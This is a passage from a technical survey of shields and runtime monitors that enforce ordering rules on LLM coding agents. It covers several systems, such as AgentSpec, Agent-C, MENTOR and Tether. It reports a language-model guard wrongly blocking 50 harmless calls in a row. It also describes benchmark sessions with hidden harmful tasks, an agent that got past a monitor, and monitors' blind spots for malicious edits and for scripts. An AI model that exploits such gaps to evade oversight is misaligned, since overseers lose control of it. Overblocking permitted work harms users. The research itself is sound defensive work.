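A language model could also judge the order of events without a formula. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC, in which a model only labels each step and progression does the temporal reasoning. They used logs from a truck-delivery puzzle, a cooking game and a simulated science laboratory, all text-based. TRAC with a small labelling model detected violations at least as well as much larger models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help, so their main difficulty seems to be reasoning about order. However, the reference answers came from TRAC with perfect labels, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in a formula or in the monitor.

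Another test used synthetic traces, where labelling is trivial. Smaller models began to fail on the rule "A happens, and later B happens" once the two events were about ten steps apart, and coding sessions often involve far more than ten calls. Frontier models handled this rule well but got worse on a more complex one as the distance between events grew.

Under TRAC's soundness theorem, verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are final if every label is correct. One version restarts a rule after either verdict so that it can count repeated violations. If `plan` is true only at the planning call, that call satisfies the planning rule `(¬edit) W plan` and restarts it, so the next edit counts as a violation even though the agent has planned. Using a proposition that stays true once the agent has planned avoids this problem.

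Another version of TRAC tries to predict violations. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from the model, runs the monitor on each and uses the share that break a rule as an estimate of the risk. In the experiments it looked three steps ahead. If the risk exceeded a threshold, it intervened in one of three ways:

- It generated five alternative outputs and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
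- It added the remaining formula to the prompt in plain English.
- It took the next action from a copy of the model that had been told only to obey the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and task rewards stayed broadly similar. This method makes violations less likely but does not block a forbidden call the way a shield does.

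Prediction may work less well for coding agents. TRAC samples future steps without new input from the environment, but a coding agent's next call often depends on a file it hasn't read or a test it hasn't run. Sampling also requires extra model calls at every step, which would take far more computation than ContrAgent's checks. For the four coding rules, a shield can check the proposed call directly, without a prediction.

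## Stopping a forbidden call and steering the agent to an allowed one

A shield that checks only the next call can let an agent reach a dead end under some rules, but not under the planning, reading or commit rules. If the shield blocks an edit because no plan exists, the agent can always call `update_plan` and try again. Under the reading rule it can read the file first, and under the commit rule it can carry on without committing. For these rules, the shield only needs to look up the monitor's next state.

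Now suppose the run must also end with a commit. The agent can run the tests but can't be sure they will pass. If they keep failing until the agent has used up its calls, the run ends without a commit. None of the earlier calls broke a rule, so a shield that looked only one call ahead would have had nothing to block.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a water tank to show why a shield must sometimes block an action before any rule is broken. The level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and after each change the valve must keep its position for three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but up to 6 litres may flow in before the valve can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

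### The safety game

To find dead ends in advance, a program can treat the run as a game between the agent and its environment. In each turn, the agent makes a call and the environment returns a result. A safety game has a set of forbidden states, and the agent wins if the game never enters one of them. The program finds the states from which the agent can win by removing all the others:

1. Remove every forbidden state.
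2. Remove every state in which each available call has at least one possible result that leads to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

In symbols, let W₀ be the set of states that are not forbidden, and let δ(s, a, r) be the state that follows state s after call a and result r. Each round computes

W<sub>i+1</sub> = { s ∈ W<sub>i</sub> : for some call a, δ(s, a, r) ∈ W<sub>i</sub> for every possible result r }

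The set that remains at the end is called the winning region. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) reports that the time to compute it grows only in proportion to the number of moves in the game.

Here is a small game for an agent that has to commit before it runs out of calls. In state U3, the tests have not passed since the last edit and three calls remain. In state P3, they have passed since the last edit and three calls remain. The other states follow the same pattern, and every call reduces the number by one. The agent has four kinds of call:

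- `edit` always leads to a U state.
- `read` changes only the number of calls left.
- `test` leads from U to P if the tests pass, and to U again if they fail. From P it always leads to P, because under the commit rule a later failure does not cancel an earlier pass.
- `commit` ends the run successfully from P and breaks the commit rule from U.

U0 and P0 are forbidden because the run has ended without a commit. The first round removes U1, where committing breaks the rule and any other call leads to U0 or P0. The second round removes U2, where editing, reading or a failed test leads to U1. The third round removes U3 in the same way. P1, P2 and P3 remain because the agent can commit immediately from each.

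The next table compares this game with two weaker checks. It lists the calls that each would allow:

| State | The call itself breaks no rule | Some results still allow a commit | No results can prevent a commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | all four | all four | `read`, `test`, `commit` |
| P2 | all four | `read`, `test`, `commit` | `read`, `test`, `commit` |
| P1 | `commit` | `commit` | `commit` |
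| U3 | `edit`, `read`, `test` | `edit`, `read`, `test` | none |
| U2 | `edit`, `read`, `test` | `test` | none |
| U1 | none | none | none |

A shield built from the game follows the last column. In P3 it forbids further edits because the tests might fail on the new code. In U3 it allows nothing, even though every bug fix passes through a U state after its first edit. No shield can guarantee a commit from there, so the problem is the requirement.

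The simplest remedy is to let the agent end the run by handing the problem to a person. If a fifth call, `hand_over`, ends the run safely from any state, every state with at least one call left is in the winning region. The agent can then edit and test freely until it has one call left, at which point the shield allows only `hand_over`, or `commit` if the tests have passed.

Another option is to treat results as random instead of planning for the worst case. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for robots and similar machines that can do this. If every test run has some fixed chance of passing, an agent that keeps trying will succeed with probability one. The shield's calculation requires the set of possible results, but not their probabilities. A fixed chance of passing is a doubtful assumption for coding, however, because the result depends mostly on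 the agent's own patch. An agent that can't find the bug may fail the same test forever, and in practice it has only a limited number of calls.

### Minimal interference

A good shield also restricts the agent as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues call this minimum interference, meaning that the shield may forbid an action only if that action could endanger safety. A shield built from the winning region meets this requirement by allowing every call whose possible results all stay inside the region.

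Their proof considers any action that such a shield forbids. After that action, some sequence of results that the environment model permits leads to a violation whatever the agent does. The proof then constructs a random environment in which every result that the model permits has a non-zero probability. There, the agent could not reduce the risk of a violation to zero after taking the action. The shield can't distinguish this environment from the real one, so it had to forbid the action.

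The same construction is also maximally permissive, meaning it allows every strategy that is certain to win. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that the original work on shielding already built shields this way.

The shield interferes only as much as the guarantee requires, but that can still be a lot, because both the guarantee and the model may be stricter than the user needs. In state P3, for example, the shield forbids even a correction to a comment, because in the model any edit could make the tests fail. If the model distinguished comments from code, the shield could allow that edit.

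Minimal interference is harder to define for obligations, because no single call breaks them. Anand and colleagues prove that the STARs shield can steer gently enough to barely reduce the probability of any opening sequence that could still lead to a compliant run. The maximum length of these sequences and the limit on the reduction can both be chosen freely. This suits a robot that operates indefinitely, since even gentle steering works eventually, but a coding run might end first.

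### Triggered rules and forms of intervention

Once a shield has identified a forbidden call, the harness can respond in several ways. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let the author of each rule choose the response. Their rules consist of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In this notation, the commit rule might be:

```
rule @test_before_commit
trigger git_commit
check !tests_passed_since_edit
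enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

When the agent is about to commit, AgentSpec evaluates the condition after `check` and, if it is true, applies the enforcement. `tests_passed_since_edit` is a Python function that receives the user's request and the trace so far. Someone has to write its record-keeping by hand.

AgentSpec provides four enforcements:

- `stop` ends the run instead of making the call.
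- `user_inspection` asks a person, who either permits the call or ends the run.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author has specified.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model that it has violated the rule and lets it plan a corrective action.

Ending the run makes sense if the forbidden call suggests a serious problem, such as an attack. For the commit rule, ending the run would abandon a session that may need only one more test run. Asking a person works well for destructive calls and for rules with many legitimate exceptions, but each question interrupts someone. A coding harness would also need a third answer that rejects the call but lets the agent continue, which AgentSpec's formal definition of `user_inspection` doesn't include.

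AgentSpec can trigger rules before an action, after a result, or when the agent finishes. The finishing rule could therefore use `invoke_action` to insert the missing test run.

In one of the reinforcement learning designs by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield also replaces forbidden actions with allowed ones, but without the learner needing to be told. This would suit a coding agent poorly, because the agent reads the result of every call. If it asked for `git commit` and received test output, it might proceed as if the commit had succeeded. The harness should at least tell the agent that it ran a different command.

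In the other design, the shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A coding harness could similarly offer only the tools that the rules allow at that moment. It could withhold `edit_file` until a plan exists, but withholding `bash` would also prevent searches and test runs.

The most practical response is usually to deny the call and return a message naming a call that the agent can make instead. Otherwise, the agent may stall. For example, Anand and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against written rules. In an airline-booking task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly judged that the user had to confirm them first. The agent cycled through the same three calls until it reached its limit. For the commit rule, a useful message would say that the tests have not passed since the last edit and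 give the `pytest` command to run.

### Agent-C: discarding a call and generating another

A harness can also discard a forbidden call before it becomes part of the conversation. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that does this. It has its own language for rules, in which the reading rule could be:

`Before(edit_file(path = f1), True, read_file(path = f2), f1 == f2)`

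The agent must call `read_file` with a given path before it calls `edit_file` with the same path. The `True` applies this rule to every edit.

The commit rule is harder to express because `Before` can require an earlier test run that passed, but doesn't check whether an edit came afterwards. A developer could catch such an edit with a `state()` check, which calls a read-only function supplied by the tool's developers. The function could compare the current files with the version that last passed the tests.

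With an open-weight model, whose output the harness can control token by token, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model generates a tool name and then the arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate it again.
2. Agent-C appends the complete call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A constraint solver checks whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy the rules.
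4. If one exists, the harness runs the call.
5. If none exists, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool name and the model generates another call. Penalties make it less likely to repeat the same violation.
6. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C issues a call named `emit_error`. This call changes nothing except the next prompt, which now includes possible reasons for the failure.

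If an agent tried to commit untested code, Agent-C would discard the `git commit` call, and the model might then generate `pytest`. The rejected call never enters the history, so it can't affect the model's later output. But the model gets no explanation until its attempts run out, so it may try several other forbidden calls first.

Companies that serve closed models do not give users the probability of every possible next token, so Agent-C can't return to the middle of these models' responses. Instead, it waits for the whole response and checks the call in it. If the call fails the check, Agent-C discards the response and resends the prompt. The check is equally strict, but each retry means processing the whole prompt again.

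Agent-C also checks the rules when the model writes a final message instead of a call. If an obligation is still open, Agent-C ends the run anyway and marks it as an error. So under the finishing rule, it would report untested edits but not make the agent test them.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace remains compliant after any call that Agent-C allows, and that every run that ends without an error mark satisfies the rules. These proofs do not guarantee that the agent will complete its task, since an agent could produce only `emit_error` calls and remain compliant.

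"Compliant" here means that at least one continuation could satisfy the rules, the criterion in the middle column of the table above. ContrAgent, the monitor by Xiao and colleagues, applies a similar criterion to each contract separately. For coding, this criterion seems a better default than the strict game because it lets an agent work on a bug without a guarantee that the tests will ever pass. However, the agent may run out of calls before meeting its obligation.

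### MENTOR: marking the calls that make progress

MENTOR does use a game, and it tells the agent which calls would bring it closer to finishing. A game solver normally produces a single winning strategy, which specifies a move for every situation. This would be far too rigid for a coding agent, which has to decide for itself what to read and edit. MENTOR instead uses a strategy template, a short set of conditions that leaves many winning strategies open. In the version that Anand, Nayak and Schmuck developed for games that may go on forever, a template contains three kinds of condition:

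- Never make an unsafe move.
- If the game keeps returning to the states where a certain group of moves is available, keep making moves from that group. They call this a live group.
- Make certain other moves, called co-live moves, only a limited number of times.

Suppose an agent in an endless session must keep testing its code, and two commands can run the tests. Both commands belong to one live group. If one stops working, the agent can use the other without a program solving the game again. A program can also combine the templates for several requirements into one, unless they conflict.

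MENTOR builds its game from the LTLf formulas before any run starts. Each game state records what the rest of the run must satisfy, much like the remaining formula in progression. In each state, the template marks some calls as unsafe and some as progressing. After an untested edit, for example, the finishing rule makes `finish` unsafe and `test` progressing. The agent may also read another file, since that call is neither.

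During a run, the text version of MENTOR handles each proposed call in this way:

1. It looks up the call in the template and checks the arguments with a constraint solver.
2. If the call or its arguments are not allowed, the call does not run. The agent receives the sentence from the manual that it would have violated, together with a call that it can make instead. This is either a missing earlier step or the same call with corrected arguments.
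3. If the call is allowed, it runs. If any obligations are still open, MENTOR adds a reminder to the result and suggests a progressing call.
4. If the agent tries to finish with an obligation open, MENTOR refuses, but only until the run reaches a preset number of calls.

In the running example, an agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance. The response it receives quotes the rule and gives the exact `check_distance` call to make first.

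The limit in the last step lets the agent finish even if it can't meet an obligation, for example because every booking attempt fails. In one set of experiments, agents could make up to 40 calls, and after 25 MENTOR no longer blocked them from finishing. Because of this limit, MENTOR can't guarantee that the agent meets every obligation.

MENTOR's suggestions would be more useful for some coding rules than for others. Under the reading rule, it could supply the exact `read_file` call, but under the planning rule it could only name `update_plan`. After a failed test, a template based only on the commit rule would probably suggest rerunning the tests, but the agent needs to make a better edit first, and the formula doesn't specify which one.

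Small models may not follow written advice. If the harness has access to the model's token probabilities, MENTOR can change them directly, using a method that Anand and colleagues adapted from STARs. For a token with probability p, the new weight is:

- 0 if the token can lead only to unsafe calls
- p + ηb if the token continues a progressing call
- p otherwise

The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant η sets the strength of the push and was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter b starts at 1 and grows with each step in which the agent does not make the progressing call.

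Suppose that an agent has untested edits and a choice of three tools, and that each tool name is a single token:

| Tool | Model's own probability | With b = 1 | With b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `finish` | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| `run_tests` | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| `read_file` | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With b = 1, `run_tests` gets a weight of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. If the agent reads a file instead and the model's probabilities stay the same, the weight rises to 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, which rescales to a probability of 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. The agent can still read files, but reading becomes less likely the longer it delays running the tests.

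Tool names often span several tokens, and an allowed name may begin with the same tokens as a forbidden one. MENTOR therefore blocks a token only when every name it could lead to is unsafe. It adjusts each argument separately, so individually acceptable arguments can form a forbidden combination. To catch these, it still checks the complete call before running it.

This method would work poorly with a coding agent's general shell tool. MENTOR treats a tool name as unsafe only if every call with that name is unsafe, so it would almost never block `bash`. The command is free text, and an agent can write a commit command in many ways. Many coding agents also finish by writing a message, so there is no tool name to block. A harness with separate tools for testing, committing and finishing would suit this method much better.

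### What each design needs

The designs differ in how much access they need to the model and in how they treat an agent that wants to stop too early:

| Design | Token probabilities | Information about the environment | If the agent tries to finish with an obligation open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | not needed | whatever the check functions read | depends on whether someone has written a rule for it |
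| Agent-C, open-weight models | needed | trace and read-only functions on the tools' state | ends the run and marks an error |
| Agent-C, closed models | not needed | trace and read-only functions on the tools' state | ends the run and marks an error |
| MENTOR, text version | not needed | a game graph built from the formulas, and labelled results | refuses, up to a call limit |
| MENTOR, token version | needed | a game graph built from the formulas, and labelled results | refuses, up to a call limit |

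None of these systems needs a detailed simulation of the repository, but MENTOR's game must account for the results that the rules depend on, such as whether the tests passed. The token version also depends on the model's tokenizer and tool-call format, so developers have to adapt it for each model.

All three systems can use a language model to draft the rules. AgentSpec does not check that the agent still has an allowed call, so conflicting rules could block every call. A solver or a game can expose such conflicts before the run starts.

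A coding harness that uses a closed model can only deny calls and send messages. For the planning, reading and commit rules, a simple monitor whose message names the missing step would probably achieve most of what MENTOR's text version does. A game becomes useful when users add obligations that depend on results, such as requiring tests to pass before a commit. Agent-C was tested on retail and airline service, and MENTOR on office procedures, customer service and similar tasks, so neither has been shown to work on software tasks.

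## What the monitor can and cannot observe

A monitor's guarantee applies only to the propositions it receives. If the agent changes a file but `edit` stays false at that step, the monitor for `G(edit → O plan)` evaluates the formula correctly on a trace that doesn't match the session. A proof that the monitor is correct doesn't rule out such labelling errors, so someone has to check the labelling separately.

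The harm depends on which proposition is wrong:

| Proposition | If the monitor misses a real one | If the monitor records a false one |
|---|---|---|
| `edit` | allows an edit without a plan, or a commit of untested code | demands a plan, a read or a test that isn't needed |
| `plan`, `read` | blocks a permitted edit | allows an edit that should have waited |
| `test`, `tests_pass` | blocks a permitted commit or final message | allows untested code through |
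| `commit`, `finish` | never checks the rule | blocks an unrelated call |

When the evidence is unclear, a cautious labeller should therefore record an edit or a commit, but not a plan, a read or a test. Caution has a cost, though. If every unfamiliar shell command counted as an edit, the planning rule would block an agent that ran `make test` to look at a failure before planning. (Shields for reinforcement learning have a similar difficulty when sensors report only part of the state.)

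### Typed tools and shell commands

A call to `edit_file` names the file and contains the old and new text, so a program can set `edit(f)` from the request alone. A call to `bash` contains only a command, which may not show which files it will change. A `sed` command that rewrites a named file is easy to recognize, but `make` or `python scripts/release.py` might change a hundred files or none, depending on the contents of other files.

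Hooks have the same limitation. According to Anthropic's guide, a Claude Code hook with the matcher `Edit|Write` runs only after the agent uses a file-editing tool. A hook on shell calls receives the text of the command, and one example from Anthropic denies any command that contains `rm -rf`. Searching the text works when the command's effect is clear from its wording.

In Fan and colleagues' harness, the read-before-edit check and an automatic check of edited Python code cover only the file tools, so neither applies when the agent has only the shell. Even with every tool available, Mistral-Medium-3.5 sent 40.4% of its workspace actions through `bash` on SWE-Bench Verified, and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The harness has no separate test tool, so many of those calls were probably test runs, and the figures don't show how many edits went through the shell. But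 a monitor that labelled only the typed tools would miss a large part of the session.

Agents also do more in each call when they have only the shell. Nemotron-3 550B made 32% fewer calls on SWE-Bench Verified without the file tools, and the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54. If the monitor treats each call as one step, it can't check the order of actions within that call.

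A harness can find out which files a shell command changed, whichever program changed them, by comparing hashes of the project's files before and after the call. This is enough for the commit and finishing rules, which allow edits and only need a record of them. The planning and reading rules have to stop the edit itself, so the comparison comes too late for them unless the harness can undo the command.

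### Running the command in a disposable copy

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, make a command's effects reversible until a monitor has checked them. Their system handles each shell command as follows:

1. It places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. It runs the command and records its system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
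3. It translates these records into a sequence of abstract actions, such as `read`, `write`, `delete` and `uploadNet`. If a process writes to a file after reading one other file, for example, Tether treats the write as a `copy`.
4. It checks each abstract action against a policy and updates its record of which files hold sensitive data.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them. It forwards or drops each held network request in the same way.

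In the main example, a company wants to keep its inventory, `data/servers.csv`, off an external site. The agent may still read the inventory and may upload harmless status reports to that site. It issues three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Label of `scratch/report.txt` before the command | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| upload the report | `uploadNet` | Public | allowed |
| copy the inventory over the report | `copy` | Public | allowed; the label becomes Sensitive |
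| upload the report again | `uploadNet` | Sensitive | denied |

The two uploads are identical commands, just as `git commit` looks the same before and after a test run. Tether distinguishes them by the label, which is part of the monitor's state. The label stays with the data through any number of intermediate copies. As with the other shields, a denied action leaves the state unchanged, which Sistla and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Lean.

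They tested Tether by replaying recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. Some sessions contained only an ordinary task, while others also contained a hidden harmful one. Since these are software tasks, the results apply to coding more directly than most evidence on enforcement:

| Benchmark | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked |
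|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

These figures include only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether could trace and model it. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions fall outside this group because they can be judged only from the content of what the agent wrote, such as when it makes a malicious change to a file it was allowed to edit. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can block outright but can't yet monitor internally. This seriously limits its use for coding, because coding agents routinely start development servers and query databases. The policy was also refined on traces from the benchmarks, so it might make more errors on a new project.

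Sistla and colleagues also ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, on the same sessions. It blocked 91.6% of the harmful sessions and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When it also received Tether's policy, it blocked 89.2% and 3.5%, raising fewer false alarms than Tether but missing more attacks. Neither version detected attacks inside scripts whose behaviour the command line didn't reveal.

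Sistla and colleagues also tested Tether's own labelling. They generated workflows with known data flows between files, turned them into shell scripts that used a random mix of mechanisms, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had an agent try to get past the monitor. Both tests exposed gaps in the tracing, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. The developer of an ordering monitor could similarly generate sessions with known edits and test runs and check the monitor's labels against them.

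### Feeding file events to an ordering rule

Tether's rules control where information may flow and which files, hosts and privileges an agent may use. Tether has no proposition for a plan or a test run, but its file events could supply `edit(f)` to an ordering monitor, since each event records the file, the program that changed it and that program's parent. The planning rule could then apply to edits made inside a script, and the harness could discard any that broke the rule before they reached the project.

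The developer would have to decide which writes count as edits. `git commit` writes to the `.git` directory. If those writes counted, `edit` would be true at the commit step, so `¬edit S tests_pass` would be false and the rule would block nearly every commit. Counting writes to test caches and build output would cause similar problems. A reasonable definition would include the project's source, test and configuration files and leave out generated ones.

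Reads are harder to observe. Tether assumes that any file a process opened may have influenced its output. A recursive `grep` opens every file it searches, so Tether treats them all as read, which caused 17 of its 74 false alarms. This assumption is cautious when the goal is to keep secrets, but it would be too permissive for the reading rule, because one search across the repository would allow the agent to edit every file in it. The monitor would need stronger evidence of a read, such as a completed `read_file` call or output that contains the file's text.

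Tracing would also recover some of the order inside a single command. An ordinary shield has to allow or block `pytest && git commit -am "Fix"` before either part runs. With tracing, both parts could run in a disposable copy first, and the monitor could check that the tests had passed before the commit, then apply the result. Tether doesn't do this now, and a developer would have to add an abstract action for a finished test run.

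### Empty plans and trivial tests

Even a complete record of system calls wouldn't show whether a plan is good. An empty plan satisfies a rule that checks only the tool's name. The rule language of Anand and colleagues has functions that can reject an empty argument or count the items in a list, so a rule could require a call to `plan` to include at least one step. A plan whose only step is "fix the bug" would still pass, because deciding whether the steps suit the task takes judgement.

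`tests_pass` often comes from an exit code, the number a command returns to report success or failure, so it is less objective than it looks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied SWE-bench Verified runs in which agents had only a shell. They point out that a failing exit code may come from a failed test, a broken environment or another command in the same call.

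A successful exit code can mean just as little. An assertion stops the program if a value is wrong, but a print statement only displays the value, so a test file that contains only prints exits successfully unless it crashes. The agent may learn a lot from the printed values, but the monitor would record a pass even if they were all wrong. Prints outnumbered assertions in the test files of all five models whose test content Chen and colleagues analyzed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 prints and 5 assertions per solved issue, counting only the runs in which it created test files.

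Exit codes were also a poor indicator of whether an issue was solved. On average, 19.75% of the calls that ran agent-written tests returned an error on solved issues and 21.32% on unsolved ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of those errors were presumably intended, since a test that reproduces a bug should fail before the fix.

When agents do write assertions, most are not trivial. For each of the five models, more than half of the assertions required an exact value. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of tests in open-source projects, reached a similar conclusion. It classes an assertion as weak if it checks only that something exists, has a certain type or meets a yes-or-no condition. Weak assertions made up 14.63% of those in agents' tests, somewhat more than in human-written tests.

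Strong assertions can still test the wrong things. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a program for building other software. It passed all the tests they had generated for it, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Fixing the missing and incomplete features took about another week. As the programs grew, confidence in them depended more on evidence from outside the agent, such as existing tests and realistic workloads.

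For the commit rule, the best source of `tests_pass` is therefore a test suite that the agent didn't write. The harness could provide a test tool that runs a fixed command, reads the test runner's report and requires a minimum number of tests to have run. If the agent may edit the tests, the tool should also report any changes to them. `tests_pass` would then have a definite meaning, although it wouldn't prove that the code is correct.

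### Checking the labeller

Some labels come from hand-written rules. To score traces against a plan, Liu and colleagues used a program that assigns each action to a phase. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first patch and as validation afterwards. When an agent runs a short Python program from the shell, the labelling program parses the code and looks for file changes, assertions and imports of testing libraries.

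Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels. The researchers and the program agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good evidence that phases are easy to recognize, but the sample was favourable. It consisted of the first occurrence of each of the four phases in 20 runs from each of four models, and the total reaches 320 only if every sampled run contained all four phases. The check is weaker evidence about later actions and about edits that the program missed. A missed edit can also cause later actions to be mislabelled, because the program distinguishes validation from reproduction by whether a patch has already occurred.

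When tool results are free text, Anand and colleagues' MENTOR shield uses a language model to label them. Before the first tool call, the model also converts the user's request into structured fields, such as origin, destination and travel class. After a call that returns text, it picks one label from a short list, or none. For example, it might label a reply about the distance between two cities "500 km or more". Ordinary code makes all the later decisions.

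They varied the labeller while keeping the rest of the shield the same. The table gives the chance that three runs of a task all succeed, in retail customer service and in another set of procedural tasks called Sneaky Sasquatch:

| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 agent | Sneaky Sasquatch, Gemma 4 agent | Retail, Qwen3 agent | Retail, Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% | 35% | 31% |
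| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 7% | 42% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6 | 2% | 9% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 5% | 44% | 28% |

In Sneaky Sasquatch, a poor labeller was worse than no shield. Without a shield, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all five runs on 33% of tasks and the Gemma 4 agent on 23%, and succeeding in five runs is harder than succeeding in three. In retail, the choice of labeller made little difference, perhaps because the labels are easier to assign or because fewer outcomes depend on them. A developer therefore can't assume a labeller that works in one setting will work in another.

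Anand and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate GPT-4.1's labels and tested it on a family of tasks left out of its training. It came close to GPT-4.1 mini, so a labeller doesn't have to be large. They acknowledge that using any model as the labeller makes the shield less predictable. A coding harness can avoid much of this unpredictability because test runners, compilers and `git` can report results in fixed formats that ordinary code can read. The model is then needed only for questions such as whether a plan addresses the user's request.

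### When the order itself is uncertain

So far the trace has been a single sequence, but harnesses can run calls at the same time. Fan and colleagues' harness runs up to eight read-only calls in parallel. None of those calls changes a file, so the order in which they finish doesn't affect the four rules.

The monitor can miss an untested edit when two agents work in the same directory. Suppose one agent starts the tests, the other edits a file while they are running, and then the tests pass. If the log records each call when it finishes, the edit appears before the pass, so the commit rule is satisfied even though the tests may have loaded the old version of the file. To prevent this, the monitor should record which version of the code the tests started on and accept the pass only for that version.

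Agents that work separately and exchange messages may not have a common log. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adapts temporal logic to this case. In this logic, one event is in another's past only if information could have travelled from the first to the second, either within one agent or through a chain of messages, and events with no such connection have no order.

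Bollig's example is a code review. A TestRunner runs the tests, a Security agent looks for vulnerabilities, and a Committer decides whether to merge a proposed change, called the candidate. The part of the Committer's condition that concerns testing is:

`@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)`

`@TestRunner` refers to the TestRunner's latest event in the Committer's past. The first half requires the test result to concern the same candidate as the proposal. The second half uses "since" to require that the tests passed and no failure has followed. A similar pair of conditions covers the Security agent.

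Suppose events happen in this order:

1. The TestRunner records that the required tests have passed and sends a report.
2. The Committer receives the report.
3. The TestRunner finds a failure in a further check and sends an update, which is delayed.
4. The Committer receives a proposal to merge and evaluates the condition.

The condition is true, so the Committer merges. A log of the whole system would show the failure before the merge, but the message reporting it had not reached the Committer. Bollig states that the rule means "merge once the required checks have passed, unless a later visible failure has appeared". No monitor on the Committer's side can act on a message that hasn't arrived, so a user who wants every check to finish first has to add that wait to the workflow.

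To evaluate such conditions, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts how many events of every other agent are in its past. It also stores the truth value of each part of the formula at the latest of those events. Every message carries the sender's counts and values, and the receiver copies any entries newer than its own. If the TestRunner's second event was the pass and its third was sending the report, the Committer's count for the TestRunner is 3, and a failure at event 4 is outside the Committer's past. The counts also prevent an old pass that arrives late from overwriting a newer failure. Bollig gives a Lean-checked proof that the locally computed values always match the formula's definition.

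Bollig has built a prototype but hasn't yet evaluated it on realistic workflows. The logic assumes that agents share no memory and communicate only through messages. Many coding agents share a working directory, where one agent's edit can affect another without any message. The approach would fit better if each agent worked in its own copy of the repository and sent its changes to the others in messages.

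## What enforcement does to compliance and to the task

A shield with the right formula and accurate labels makes an agent follow its rule, but the agent may then solve fewer tasks or use more calls, tokens and time on each one. Compliance, task success and resource use therefore need to be measured separately.

Several published scores count a solved task only if the agent also followed the rules. Enforcement can raise such a score without helping the agent solve any more tasks, because tasks it used to solve while breaking a rule now count.

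### Seven models and twelve procedures

Elkoussy and Perez come closest to measuring order by itself. In an experiment from July 2026, they gave seven models written procedures built from twelve templates, at five levels of difficulty. In one template, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, and passes the results to a third tool that adds them. The tools do integer arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so general knowledge doesn't help. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. An answer counts as correct only if it is the right integer, and compliance is the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfies.

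Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

- **No enforcement:** the agent works freely, and a program scores the trace afterwards.
- **Block-and-warn:** the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and sends the agent a warning. If the agent's very next call is identical, with the same tool and arguments, the software treats it as a deliberate override and runs it.
- **Soft-block:** the software blocks the call in the same way but has no override, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

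| Model | Compliance: none | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: none | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
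| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
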